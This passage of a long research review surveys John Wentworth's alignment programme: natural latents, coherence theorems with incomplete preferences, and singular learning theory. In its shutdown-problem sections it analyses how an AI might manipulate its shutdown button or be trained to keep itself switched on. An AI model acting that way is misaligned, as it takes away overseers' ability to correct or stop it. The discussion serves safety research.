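Finally, they were worried by the lack of experiments. Wentworth had called the hypothesis mainly an empirical claim, and in April, September and December 2021 he had sounded optimistic about testing it soon, yet almost two years after he announced the project there had been no major test. He answered that he was trying to find the right answers quickly, and ran experiments when they would help him do so, but was not trying to produce results that would stand up to critics. He had a fair reason for delay, because an experiment can easily measure the wrong thing if the theory is still vague, but the same reasoning could justify putting off experiments indefinitely.

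Nate Soares of MIRI published a blunter review later that month. He had pursued a similar idea some years earlier and liked Wentworth's intuitions, but he thought Wentworth read too much into his own mathematics. One theorem he examined closely required infinitely many variables and implied nothing about any finite number of them. He objected that the theorem couldn't explain the concept "window", because the world contains only finitely many windows.

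Soares also examined a theorem that Wentworth had generalised from classical statistics. It assumes that a small summary of the data exists and concludes that the probability distribution must have a simple form. Soares thought the interesting question was why small summaries exist so often, which the theorem does not explain. Wentworth conceded that this was a "great big gap" that he hadn't paid enough attention to. Soares also expected that any definition loose enough to include windows would admit a huge number of natural abstractions, and that a mind's design, training and goals would largely determine which of them it used. If so, the hypothesis could be true but of little use for predicting what an AI thinks about.

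### Natural latents

Wentworth's answer to the complaints about infinity was a new definition, which he developed with his collaborator David Lorell. They set it out with proofs in *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025). A latent variable is something that a model uses to explain observations without being one of them, as the temperature of a room explains the readings of the thermometers in it. A latent is natural over a set of observations if it meets two conditions:

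- Mediation: to someone who knows the latent, the observations reveal nothing further about each other.
- Redundancy: each observation is enough, on its own, to determine the latent.

For example, suppose a room is equally likely to be warm or cold. Several sensors report which it is, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of being wrong. Any two of them agree 82% of the time, so one reading helps predict another. But someone who already knows the temperature learns nothing about one reading from another, because the sensors' errors are independent. The temperature therefore mediates between the readings.

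The state of the room isn't very redundant across single sensor readings, because one reading reduces the uncertainty about it only from one bit to 0.47 bits. Grouping the sensors solves this. If nine sensors on the left wall count as one observation and nine on the right wall as another, either wall alone leaves only about 0.005 bits of uncertainty.

| Candidate latent | Mediates between the walls? | Redundant across the walls? |
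|---|---|---|
| Whether the room is warm | Yes | Very nearly |
| Full record of the left wall's readings | Yes | No: the right wall can't reveal which left-hand sensors were wrong |
| Nothing at all (a constant) | No | Yes |

The temperature contains exactly what the two walls have in common. The record of the left wall also includes details that the right wall doesn't share, and the constant leaves out the shared information.

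The central theorem in Wentworth and Lorell's paper is that a latent that mediates between the observations determines any latent that is redundant across them. To prove the exact case, let Λ mediate between *X*₁ and *X*₂, and let *X*₁ and *X*₂ each determine Λ′, so that Λ′ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂). Given any value of Λ, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are too. But *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are also always equal, and independent quantities can always be equal only if they are constant. Λ′ therefore has only one possible value for each value of Λ.

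The theorem tolerates small errors, which the earlier mathematics had not handled well. With two observations, if mediation fails by *m* bits and redundancy by *r* bits, Λ leaves at most *m* + 2*r* bits of uncertainty about Λ′. In the paper's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and then another 1,000. The second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. By the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side it was.

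Wentworth and Lorell then apply this to two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations but may explain them with different latents. They assume that each agent's latent fully accounts for the connection between the observations. Alice's latent is then guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

The "if" direction follows from the central theorem, since Bob's latent mediates and Alice's is redundant. For the "only if" direction, Bob could use *X*₁ itself as his latent, because *X*₂ gives no further information about *X*₁ once *X*₁ is known. He could also use *X*₂, for the same reason. Alice's latent is a function of Bob's in both cases only if each observation determines it, which is the redundancy condition.

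In the warm room, this means that the temperature must be recoverable even from an alien's very strange concepts, so long as those concepts explain why the two walls agree. The result is attractive to anyone who hopes to find human concepts inside an AI. It doesn't require the agents to be optimal at anything, but it does assume that they reason with probabilities and make the same predictions about the observations.

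The theorem leaves several of the 2023 criticisms unanswered. It assumes, rather than proves, that the agents divide the world into the same two observations. One quantity can be a function of another and still be hard to compute from it. Many sets of observations also have no natural latent. An exact one exists only where the observations share some quantity on which they always agree, and are otherwise independent.

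This is not a selection theorem either, because it includes no process that keeps some minds and discards others. Wentworth and Lorell fill that gap with an informal argument. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so a system with little capacity to pass information from its inputs to its predictions should tend to use it. It is also the largest redundant variable, so a system that can't rely on any single input should tend to track it. The argument plays a role similar to that of the storage penalty in the Gooder Regulator theorem. Turning it into a proof about trained systems would supply part of what Jenner and colleagues found missing.

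### What became of selection theorems in the plan

By the end of 2023, Wentworth's plan had two medium-term parts. The first was to understand which structures in an environment are natural abstractions, which the work on natural latents addressed. The second was to understand which internal structures training and evolution tend to produce. Wentworth wrote of this second part in *The Plan* that he "had previously framed that prong in terms of 'selection theorems'". His best guess was now that singular learning theory had the right conceptual picture for it, though he wasn't yet convinced by all of its specific measures.

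He hoped to join the two parts in a "grand theorem" showing that certain structures in a selected system come to match the natural abstractions in its environment. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a network's internals mean, mostly study what is easy to measure, such as single neurons. Wentworth thought this approach would keep failing because the right units depend on the network and its environment rather than on researchers' choices. The grand theorem would identify those units and what they represent. Developers could then try to "retarget the search" by finding a good goal among an AI's own concepts and writing it into whatever part of the AI directs its problem-solving.

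This changed Wentworth's method more than his priorities. Abstraction had already come before selection theorems in 2021, and in May 2022 AXRP introduced his research plan as "understanding agency via natural abstractions". He also kept his goal, since the grand theorem is an expanded version of the first theorem on his October 2021 list, that selected agents will reason in natural abstractions.

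In 2021 Wentworth expected to study the structure of trained systems himself once he had algorithms for finding abstractions. He never developed those algorithms to his satisfaction, so he kept working on them while researchers in singular learning theory took up the structure of trained systems.

### The image editor

In late 2023 Wentworth and Lorell tried to turn the theory into a product. They looked for natural latents inside a standard image-generating network, so that users could edit a picture by changing the things people see in it. They deliberately tried the easiest and crudest approach at each step, and expected that if this didn't produce a product, they would at least learn why.

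After three or four months the image editor did not work very well, and the team had learned little from the failure. Wentworth called the project "a pretty major mistake". When a reader asked how this fit with the encouraging result from 2022, he explained that the two experiments had succeeded to about the same degree. In 2022 he had been satisfied if a change moved anything in the image in any natural way, but he wanted the editor to move one person's head. The earlier success was therefore weaker evidence than it had sounded, and there had been little practical progress since.

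Wentworth spent most of the rest of 2024 on theory, including a toy coherence theorem and a version of natural latents for an idealised reasoner that considers every computable hypothesis. He spent several weeks on fluid mechanics, which produced nothing notable. He had hoped to make existing fluid simulators obsolete by automatically finding the few quantities that a simulation needs to track at each scale.

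Wentworth also defended his use of image generators over language models, because he wanted to learn about patterns in the physical world and thought pixels were more directly related to it than words. One commenter replied that the questions interpretability could address so far, such as when networks become modular, probably have much the same answers whatever the training data. Another pointed out that concepts are already largely picked out in text, while an image is a messy projection of a scene from one angle. The disagreement reflects the two parts of the plan. The training data may matter little to someone studying how networks learn, but Wentworth was using the network to study the world.

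Wentworth's odds of a good outcome were now "definitely below 50%", down from above 50% in 2021, mainly because he had largely given up hope that alignment research would soon settle on a shared set of questions and tools. In 2021 he had expected this by about the end of 2026. He and Lorell would have to do more of the work themselves, and they estimated that they needed to become three or four times as productive to be roughly on track. He thought this was possible, since working with Lorell had already made him about three times as productive. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the whole natural abstractions field has between one and ten full-time researchers. The field includes people with their own theories, such as Sam Eisenstat, who proposed an account of concepts called "condensation".

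### Territory first or mind first

In the 2025 update to *The Plan*, Wentworth described natural latents as a major foothold and said his main task was now to find the next one. He also renamed the two parts of the work. In one, the "territory-first" approach, researchers start from physical systems and ask which summaries suit them, regardless of the observer. His standard example is a gas in a box, where collisions between molecules amplify any uncertainty about their motion. Eventually an observer can predict only what follows from the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume, so a superintelligence with even slightly imperfect measurements would be left with the same three quantities as a physics student.

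Wentworth thought this approach had produced some real results, including the Telephone Theorem and natural latents. These results identify what information a high-level description needs, but not how to represent it or which laws connect the variables. For the gas, they would pick out energy and volume but would not give the gas laws. Jenner and colleagues had raised the question of representation almost three years earlier.

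Wentworth also wanted to know why engineers and scientists so often describe systems with boxes joined by lines, as in a circuit diagram, and whether all natural abstractions fit that format. A commenter suggested that these diagrams are common because people publish what they can follow. Nobody can draw a useful diagram of why methanol freezes at −98°C and not −96°C, because too many interactions contribute, so textbooks leave such things out. If so, the format is a fact about human minds, which would be awkward for a theory that grounds abstractions in the structure of the world.

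The "mind-first" approach trains various networks on real-world data and looks for regularities in how they represent it. If researchers could learn how a network stores the structure of its environment, they could read that structure from the network. This is close to the old question about selection, and Wentworth considered it much more open than the other approach. He thought it probably required something like singular learning theory, but didn't think that theory answered the central question of how structure in the environment comes to be represented in the network.

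### Are there too many kinds of concept?

Several commenters on the 2025 update doubted the whole approach. One thought Wentworth had jumped from a few examples to a general theory, a habit Francis Bacon criticised in the followers of Aristotle. This commenter said, for example, that natural latents lump together particular objects, such as one tree, and kinds, such as trees in general, which linguists learn to separate at the start of their training. Another compared the search for a formula for good concepts to a search for the formula for a strong economy, because many separate ideas go into an economy and probably into a mind's concepts too.

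The objection is hard to assess in the abstract. The definition of natural latents applies to trees, gases and coins, but a general theory can be true of all three and still leave out most of what is interesting about each. The theorems are useful for alignment only if they cover the concepts that matter there, and nobody has yet shown that they do. The commenter who cited Bacon thought "love" and "humour" might be natural for humans but much less so for an AI, because they depend on how the human mind is built.

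The existing evidence of convergence doesn't settle this. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn words from a few examples, and that neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognise. A critic argued in 2026 that today's networks resemble each other because they all learn from human photographs, text and code. If so, their similarity is better evidence about human records of the world than about which concepts an arbitrary mind would form.

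A separate dispute concerned how to use the concepts once researchers have found them. Retargeting the search assumes that an AI has something like a slot for its goal. One commenter doubted this and imagined making a small change to someone's brain so that they would spend 50 years on a desert island working on one problem in number theory. Sooner or later, the commenter argued, the person would wonder why they were doing it. An editor could try to remove that thought, but solving a hard problem requires the same habit of asking which questions are worth pursuing. The commenter suspected that values are spread throughout a mind, with no clean boundary between them and understanding.

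Another commenter replied that people can easily plan for goals they don't have, and that these plans are nearly as good as the ones they make for their own goals. Solving a problem by breaking it into smaller ones also means constantly switching targets. The commenter concluded that a mind's planning ability must be easy to redirect, at least briefly. The sceptic accepted this for short periods and, after a few hours of thought, became somewhat more optimistic about longer ones, but still found no edit that would keep the islander working. The exchange suggests that even a complete theory of concepts would leave a large part of the plan undone.

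### The forecasts and what happened

At the end of 2024, Wentworth set out two possible futures for AI, depending on whether models like OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, would soon be able to improve themselves broadly without human help. His median guess was that they wouldn't and that the excitement about them was "very overblown", though he wasn't very confident. If he was right, he expected AGI capable of such self-improvement in about ten years, and thought an AI winter, a period of disappointment and falling investment, was likely in the next year or so. If he was wrong, he expected that kind of AGI in two to three years.

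Almost two years later, no AI winter has come. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes how coding agents quickly took over in early 2026, as the *AI 2027* scenario had predicted. Wentworth's guess that the excitement was overblown looks wrong so far. His alternative estimate of two to three years could still prove right, since it covers the end of 2026 to the end of 2027. A commenter on the 2025 update suggested that progress would continue but that broad self-improvement was still about five years away, and events so far don't rule that out either.

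The forecasts matter to the plan because Wentworth wrote in 2023 that he would shift strategy substantially only if the time remaining fell to about 18 to 24 months. That was roughly how long he would need to build something from whatever theory existed by then. He also expected that, on a short timetable, people would have to hand much of alignment research to AI, and that their own understanding would limit how well they could judge its work. He therefore meant to keep working on foundations until very late.

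Wentworth had not published a 2026 update by 5 December, but his previous two both appeared on 31 December. Work on natural abstractions continued, and in January 2026 a former manager of MIRI's communications team began studying them full time with him, partly to write down the many ideas Wentworth had never explained publicly.

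## 2023–2024: the dispute over coherence theorems

In 2021 the programme's main example of an existing result was the coherence theorems, which are supposed to show that an agent that avoids dominated strategies behaves as if it maximised expected utility. In 2023 a philosopher argued that no such theorem exists. Over the next two years Wentworth defended the idea but gave up part of what he had based on it. An older criticism, that such theorems would reveal little even if true, was equally important.

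### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah made the older criticism in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). Suppose an observer knows what an agent would do after every possible history of events. The observer can then write down this utility function:

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the agent would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise

The agent gets the highest possible score, 1, at every step, so it maximises this function. The construction works for any agent, including a robot that only twitches. The robot has no goal in any ordinary sense, and nobody can cheat it in a trade because it wants nothing.

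Someone who pays to travel from London to Paris, on to Brussels and back to London has wasted three fares if they care only about which city they end up in, but not if they enjoy the train rides. Calling the traveller incoherent is therefore meaningful only once we have specified what the utility function may depend on. The usual coherence theorems do this partly by assuming a resource, such as money, that the agent wants only for what it can buy. Another way is to let utility depend on the state of the world at some moment, and not on how the agent reached it. Shah saw no reason to assume that an AI's preferences would have that form.

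He did expect people to build goal-directed AI, but for reasons that concern people and their training methods and don't follow from a theorem about consistent choice. A reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepted the argument as technically sound but argued that it missed an important connection between coherence and goals.

### The missing axiom

For about fifteen years, writers on AI safety had cited theorems as proof that an agent either acts as an expected utility maximiser or risks following a dominated strategy. Shah had criticised what people inferred from these theorems. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems themselves and found that none of them proves this claim about agents.

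| Result | What it establishes | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | An agent whose preferences obey certain axioms acts as if it maximised expected utility | Any link between breaking an axiom and following a dominated strategy |
| Dutch book arguments | Someone can offer an agent whose beliefs break the rules of probability a set of bets that guarantees a loss | Any constraint on preferences |
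| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that obey certain axioms behave like probabilities | Any mention of preferences or dominated strategies |
| Complete class theorem | A policy that no other policy dominates maximises expected utility under some set of probabilities | A reason for preferences to be complete and transitive, which it assumes |

The axiom that matters most in this dispute is completeness. An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent with incomplete preferences can still choose when it has to, but between some options it has a preferential gap, meaning it neither prefers one nor is indifferent. Thornley distinguishes gaps from indifference by making one option slightly better. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will prefer whichever pot gets an eleventh. Someone with a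 preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have no preference if the egg comes with a dollar.

No utility function can represent such a gap. The album would need the same utility as both the egg and the egg plus a dollar, so those two would have the same utility as each other, although the person prefers having the dollar. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, point out that such gaps are very common in ordinary life, and argue for revising decision theory to make it useful to people who have them.

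Philosophers have an argument that gaps can leave an agent worse off. Let A be the egg, B the album, and A-minus the egg with a dollar taken away. The agent prefers A to A-minus and has a gap between B and each of the others. It starts with A. Someone offers to swap A for B, and then B for A-minus. Neither swap goes against the agent's preferences, but if it accepts both, it ends up with A-minus when it could have kept A.

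Thornley answers that the agent need not accept both. It can follow a policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down.

| Offer | Agent that ignores the past | Agent with Thornley's policy |
|---|---|---|
| B for A | May accept | May accept |
| A-minus for B | May accept, and end up with A-minus | Refuses, because it gave up A, and keeps B |

The refusal leaves the agent no worse off by its own preferences, because it never preferred A-minus to B. It ends up with A or B, and it preferred no other available option to either.

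The policy never traps an agent that looks ahead into choosing something it likes less. Suppose an agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The policy forbids B because B is worse than A, and the agent likes C even less than B. Then C is also worse than A, so everything the agent could get by turning down A was worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would have kept A. The proof assumes that strict preferences are transitive, that the agent knows which offers are coming, and that it can work backwards from them. If it doesn't know or can't reason that far, the loss comes from that limitation, and complete preferences wouldn't necessarily have prevented it.

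The policy requires a memory, or a plan that serves the same purpose, because an agent holding B has to treat an offer of A-minus differently depending on whether it once had A. Wentworth had complained in 2021 that coherence theorems assume an agent without internal state, and whether an agent can follow this policy depends on that assumption.

In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gave a money-pump argument for each of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but his arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness.

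Shah replied in the comments that all theorems have assumptions, and he proved a small coherence theorem there. It assumes that the agent has a price for every switch between two situations. If the agent would pay a dollar to go from X to Y and another to go from Y to Z, it must demand at least two dollars to go back to X, or someone could take it round the loop repeatedly and profit each time. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only circular preferences, which is a much weaker result than showing that the agent maximises expected utility. The proof also assumes completeness by giving every switch a price.

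By the end, both sides accepted the mathematical result that an agent with complete, transitive preferences that avoids dominated strategies acts as an expected utility maximiser. They still disagreed about whether leaving out completeness was a serious error, since any plain-English summary of a theorem leaves something out. The omission is serious for the selection theorems programme because a selection process would have to produce complete preferences.

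### Petersen's proof

Sami Petersen generalised the argument in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Petersen's agent compares whole plans instead of single steps. At each point it discards any plan that is worse than another available plan, and any plan that it ranks equally with a discarded one. It also discards plans that were worse than another available plan at an earlier point. It may follow any plan that remains.

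Petersen proved that this agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. If the agent reasons backwards from the end, the result also holds under uncertainty, even when the probability of an event depends on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The agent must also look back at its earlier options, because similar backward reasoning without this step can still miss a sure gain. Its preferences don't have to be transitive, as long as no cycle of preferences contains a strict preference.

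### Committees that sign contracts

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth argued that efficient markets have incomplete preferences. A market can hold different portfolios at the same prices, depending on how past trades distributed wealth among its traders. The traders never agree to redistribute that wealth, so the market has no preference between distributions. Wentworth still held this view in 2021, when he proposed committees of subagents as a model of agents' goals.

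Wentworth's model was a committee that makes a change only if no member objects. If one member wants pepperoni on the pizza and another wants mushrooms, the committee keeps whichever of the two it already has. It prefers one option to another only if that option gives every member at least as much utility and some member more. Wentworth showed that such a committee can represent any preferences over finitely many options, as long as they contain no cycles. A commenter and a colleague later searched the economics literature and found no general proof that markets lack a single utility function, though the point is easy to show informally.

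Wentworth had claimed that these committees need not follow dominated strategies. Nate Soares persuaded him that this was wrong, but neither of them developed the argument for over a year. Then Thornley entered a contest with a proposal for the shutdown problem, which is to build a useful AI that doesn't try to stop people from switching it off or to make them do so. An agent with a preferential gap between being shut down and staying on would have no reason to spend resources to bring about either outcome, but the proposal fails if such gaps tend to close.

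Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argued that they do close. Their example is a committee of the two of them, with these utilities:

| Pizza | Wentworth | Lorell |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Wentworth and Lorell both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But Wentworth vetoes swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell vetoes swaps from anchovy to pepperoni, so the committee can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. They could agree in advance to give up these vetoes.

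Suppose that on 10 evenings they start with mushroom and someone offers anchovy, and on 20 evenings they start with anchovy and someone offers pepperoni.

| Agreement | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Wentworth's total | Lorell's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 70 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0 | 10 | 20 | 70 | 70 |
| Wentworth gives up his, and a coin toss decides whether Lorell does | 0 | 20 on average | 10 on average | 50 | 80 |

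Lorell gains nothing from the simple agreement, and he would lose by it if there were more than 20 anchovy evenings. The coin toss solves this by keeping the expected number of anchovy evenings the same. On average, it only replaces mushroom with pepperoni, a change both of them want. After the toss, the committee ranks all the pizzas in a single order.

The general argument applies to what Wentworth and Lorell call strongly incomplete preferences, where an agent prefers one option to another but has no preference between either of them and some third option, as with the egg, the egg plus a dollar, and the album. They argue that a suitably random agreement always improves on such preferences. If there is no such trio, the options fall into groups that can be ranked in a single order, and an option's rank serves as its utility. They conclude that an agent avoids dominated strategies only if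 it maximises utility.

Wentworth and Lorell offered this as an intuitive argument rather than a rigorous proof. It assumes that the members agree about which offers are likely, can bind themselves in advance, and can bargain without negotiations breaking down. It also treats them inconsistently, because they look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. A trader who looks ahead might accept a mushroom pizza they dislike because they expect to swap it for a sausage pizza later. Wentworth and Lorell thought the argument could be reworked for such traders, but didn't do this. They also suggested that the inconsistency is realistic if something else, such as a designer, evolution or the training of a network, completes the preferences beforehand.

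They also used the argument to tease economists, most of whom believe that real markets have no single utility function. If the economists are right, there are unsigned contracts that would benefit everyone, and whoever arranges them could take a share of the gains.

### What planning does to a gap

Thornley and Petersen replied that the vetoing committee is only one kind of agent with incomplete preferences, and an unusually timid one. If it holds the egg and could swap it for the album, then the album for the egg plus a dollar, it vetoes the first swap and never gets the dollar. An agent that follows Petersen's rule considers the whole sequence and won't settle for the egg alone. The contract thus fixes a fault in the veto rule that an agent can also avoid by planning. Petersen proved that such planners never follow a dominated strategy, so Wentworth and Lorell's conclusion is false as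 a general statement.

Wentworth suspected that small examples tacitly assume that most trades will never come up, and that gaps in an agent's preferences would matter less in a larger world. Petersen answered that the proof doesn't depend on the number of choices or options.

But planning also limits how an agent with gaps in its preferences can choose. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent chooses between the egg and the album or between the egg plus a dollar and the album. If each choice is considered separately, the agent could reasonably take either item. However, taking the egg in the first case and the album in the second is a bad plan, because taking the album in the first and the egg plus a dollar in the second gives the same chance of the album and a dollar more whenever the agent gets the egg. Petersen's rule compares whole plans, so it rules out the bad one. Each of the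 three remaining plans is one that some agent with complete preferences would follow.

Wentworth raised this kind of worry in his reply to *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* some months later. In his view, the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as though its preferences were complete. If the plan involves the button being pressed, the agent will make sure it is pressed.

Petersen answered that a choice doesn't reveal a preference. An agent that takes the album today might take the egg if offered both again, even if the album came with a dollar. Anyone who had recorded the agent as indifferent would predict the wrong choice. Thornley's proposal depends on the agent having no preference among the permitted plans before it picks one. Thornley adds further conditions to keep it from tampering with the button. Petersen had also shown that choices the agent didn't foresee can close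 the gaps in its preferences only to a limited extent, and never all of them.

Another commenter imagined an AI that could arrange to be shut down temporarily and restarted under better conditions. The AI would have to either forgo a sure gain or manipulate the shutdown button. Petersen thought the general results gave grounds for optimism, but hadn't yet worked out how an agent that satisfied all of Thornley's conditions would behave. Wentworth regarded that as the main open question, because he wanted a safe agent to have a preferential gap that shows in its behaviour.

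### The toy coherence theorem

In 2024 Wentworth and Lorell took a different approach in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, using a setting without trades, money or opponents. The world is in one of several states. At each time step the agent sees the state and the time and chooses an action, which determines the next state with certainty. A policy lists what the agent would do in every state at every time. Only the state at the final time *T* has value.

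If all final states are equally valuable, every policy is optimal. According to the theorem, the policies that are optimal only in this trivial case are exactly those whose choices contradict each other in a way that links all the final states.

To prove this, Wentworth and Lorell work backwards from the end. A state is worth as much as the best state that the agent can reach from it in one step:

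*V*(*s*, *t*) = max *V*(*s*′, *t* + 1), over all states *s*′ reachable from *s*

An optimal policy always moves to a reachable state with the highest value. Suppose that the policy chooses *a* over *b* from one state and, at the same time step, *b* over *a* from another. The first choice is optimal only if *a* is worth at least as much as *b*, and the second only if *b* is worth at least as much as *a*, so *a* and *b* must have equal value. The final states that the policy reaches from them must then have equal value too. Equality is transitive, so if a chain of these equalities includes every final state, they all have the same value and only the trivial case is left. Otherwise, the final states fall into separate groups. The policy's choices between groups never form a cycle, so the groups can be ranked, and their ranks serve as values.

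For example, suppose a robot has one move left in a house with a kitchen, a study and a hall. From any room it can go to either of the others or stay where it is. The table shows where the robot goes under each of four policies.

| Policy | From kitchen | From study | From hall | Values that make it optimal (kitchen, study, hall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the kitchen | kitchen | kitchen | kitchen | 1, 0, 0 |
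| Avoid the study | kitchen | kitchen | hall | 1, 0, 1 |
| Stay put | kitchen | study | hall | only equal values |
| Go round | study | hall | kitchen | only equal values |

If the rooms were worth 3, 2 and 1, a robot that stayed put in the hall would end with 1 when it could have had 3. The policy would not be optimal for any other unequal values either, since the robot turns down each room in favour of every other. But if the doors were locked, staying put would be optimal whatever the rooms were worth, because the robot would have no alternatives.

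Wentworth had introduced the idea a few months earlier in *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, which begins with a program that calculates Fibonacci numbers. Each number has to equal the sum of the two before it, so comparing the numbers in a stored list with their neighbours reveals an error. The values of states are linked in a similar way.

The theorem avoids Shah's objection by limiting what the agent may value. If the agent could also receive rewards along the way, any policy would be optimal for some set of rewards, as in Shah's construction. Wentworth and Lorell concluded that coherence rules out some behaviour when an agent acts now for a distant goal. The theorem also allows for small errors. If the robot that stays put has to come within 0.1 of the best possible result from every room, the values of the rooms can differ by at most 0.1. Wentworth and Lorell took this to answer the objection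 that coherence theorems apply only to optimal agents. It is a fair answer when the permitted error is small compared with the differences in value, but training doesn't guarantee that the error will be that small.

Uncertainty is the most important thing the theorem leaves out. The proof works only if the agent can see the whole state of the world, and a fuller theorem would also have to derive the agent's probabilities. The agent in the theorem also has no memory of its own.

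One commenter asked what happens if the state includes a record of the past. With a complete record, each state has only one possible predecessor, so the policy never faces the same pair of options from two different states. No contradiction can arise, and the theorem excludes nothing. The theorem therefore has content only to the extent that states omit information about how they were reached.

The theorem also doesn't settle the dispute with Thornley. An agent might sometimes choose the egg and sometimes the album, do the same when the egg comes with a dollar, and always prefer the egg with the dollar to the egg without. If these are the only final states, its policy is optimal under the theorem only when all three are worth the same. But the agent has never chosen an option it likes less than an available alternative. Wentworth and Lorell would reply that coherence concerns the preferences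 an agent reveals by its choices, regardless of any others it may have.

A commenter on the toy theorem accepted it but asked why anyone should expect a superintelligence to come from the limited set of agents that maximise utility over particular outcomes. The commenter thought people were moving too easily from "representable as a utility maximiser" to something that would look like one inside. A later reviewer valued the post as a simple example for people who argue that some irrationality is good, because all it assumes about rationality is that an agent tries not to defeat its own purposes.

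### What selection adds

Money-pump arguments come from philosophy, where they are meant to show what rationality requires. As Thornley pointed out, AI researchers use the same arguments to predict what advanced agents will be like. The prediction works only if some process removes agents that violate those requirements. Grace (2021) had already offered a version of such a process in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, a reply to Shah. She treated coherence as a pressure that can act when agents reform themselves or when some process designs and selects them.

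Selection supplies a standard from outside the agent, which rationality can't do. A rational traveller may go round in circles for pleasure, but a training process that scores where the traveller ends up and deducts the fares will favour one who stays at home. A later commenter on Shah's post made this argument about reinforcement learning, saying it would eliminate any preference for running in circles. Another replied that the argument was good but supplied the premise Shah had said was missing. Training makes agents care about outcomes because developers score outcomes, and the coherence theorems contribute only what follows from that.

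Selection can also push agents towards complete preferences without money pumps. Suppose a training process scores A at 5, A-minus at 4 and B at 3. An agent with Thornley's policy never ends up with A-minus, but if it trades A for B half the time, it averages 4. Training will favour a rival that always keeps A and averages 5. Because a numerical score ranks every pair of outcomes, it pushes agents towards complete preferences over the outcomes they meet in training. Wentworth wrote in 2019 that selection usually neither favours nor penalises agents whose choices depend on their past, but this holds only while the different pasts lead to equally good scores.

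Like any training pressure, this one acts only on choices that come up in training, and it doesn't guarantee that the agent will rank new outcomes the same way.

It also makes the shutdown proposal harder to carry out. Suppose developers want an agent to prefer good work to poor work while it is running, but to have no preference between either of these and being shut down. With a single score, shutdown can't tie with both. If it ties with poor work, it scores below good work, and training will reward the agent for keeping itself switched on. To avoid this, developers would need a different way of scoring, such as comparing the agent's work only across runs in which shutdown came at the same time.

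## 2023–2026: singular learning theory and the study of what training favours

By the end of 2023, Wentworth was mostly leaving the question of what training selects to researchers in singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed to describe Bayesian learning.

A Bayesian learner starts by giving some weight to every possible setting of its parameters. After each example, it multiplies each setting's weight by the probability that setting gave to what happened. Settings that predict badly soon have almost no weight left. Money moves in much the same way between gamblers betting on the same events, except that the learner includes every possible setting from the start.

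### How accuracy competes with breadth

Watanabe worked out where the weight ends up. To a good approximation, after *n* examples each region of parameter space has a score of

*nL* + *λ* ln *n*

and the region with the lowest score holds nearly all the weight. *L* is the lowest average loss in the region, where the loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. *λ* is the region's learning coefficient, which measures how small a target the region's good settings make. More exactly, the settings whose loss comes within ε of the region's best fill a volume that shrinks roughly like ε^*λ* as ε gets smaller. The coefficient is half the effective parameter count that Bushnaq and colleagues used in their argument about modules.

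A rough derivation shows where the logarithm comes from. After *n* examples, a setting whose loss is ε above the best has e^(−*n*ε) times the best setting's weight. Only settings whose loss is within about 1/*n* of the best therefore have weight comparable to the best setting's. These settings fill a volume of about (1/*n*)^*λ*, and each has a weight of about e^(−*nL*). Multiplying the two gives a total weight of about e^−(*nL* + *λ* ln *n*), so the lowest score means the most weight.

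Suppose region A has a loss of 0.100 and a learning coefficient of 50, while region B has a loss of 0.098 and a coefficient of 100. B predicts slightly better, but a much smaller fraction of its parameter settings come close to its best loss.

| Examples | Score of A | Score of B | Favoured region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,461 | 1,901 | A |
| 100,000 | 10,576 | 10,951 | A |
| 317,000 | 32,333 | 32,333 | tie |
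| 1,000,000 | 100,691 | 99,382 | B |

The switch is abrupt. By this formula, 3,000 examples before the tie the odds are more than 200 to 1 for A, and 3,000 examples after it they are more than 200 to 1 for B. (The formula leaves out smaller terms, which would move the tie somewhat.)

This qualifies the claim in Wentworth's 2021 list that selection favours broad optima. If two solutions are equally accurate, the broader one is favoured. But *nL* grows in proportion to the amount of data and *λ* ln *n* grows much more slowly, so with enough data a more accurate solution is always favoured, however narrow it is.

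The learning coefficient also defines breadth where second derivatives can't. The determinant that caused the sign error in 2021 measures how sharply the loss curves, and it is zero whenever some direction has no curvature. For a network with one parameter *w* and a loss of *w*⁴, the second derivative is zero at *w* = 0, so the curvature formula gives an infinitely large region, although the true region is finite. Keeping the loss below one hundred-millionth requires *w* to stay within 0.01 of zero, compared with 0.0001 for a loss of *w*².

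| Loss | Second derivative at 0 | Learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| *w*² | 2 | 1/2 |
| *w*⁴ | 0 | 1/4 |
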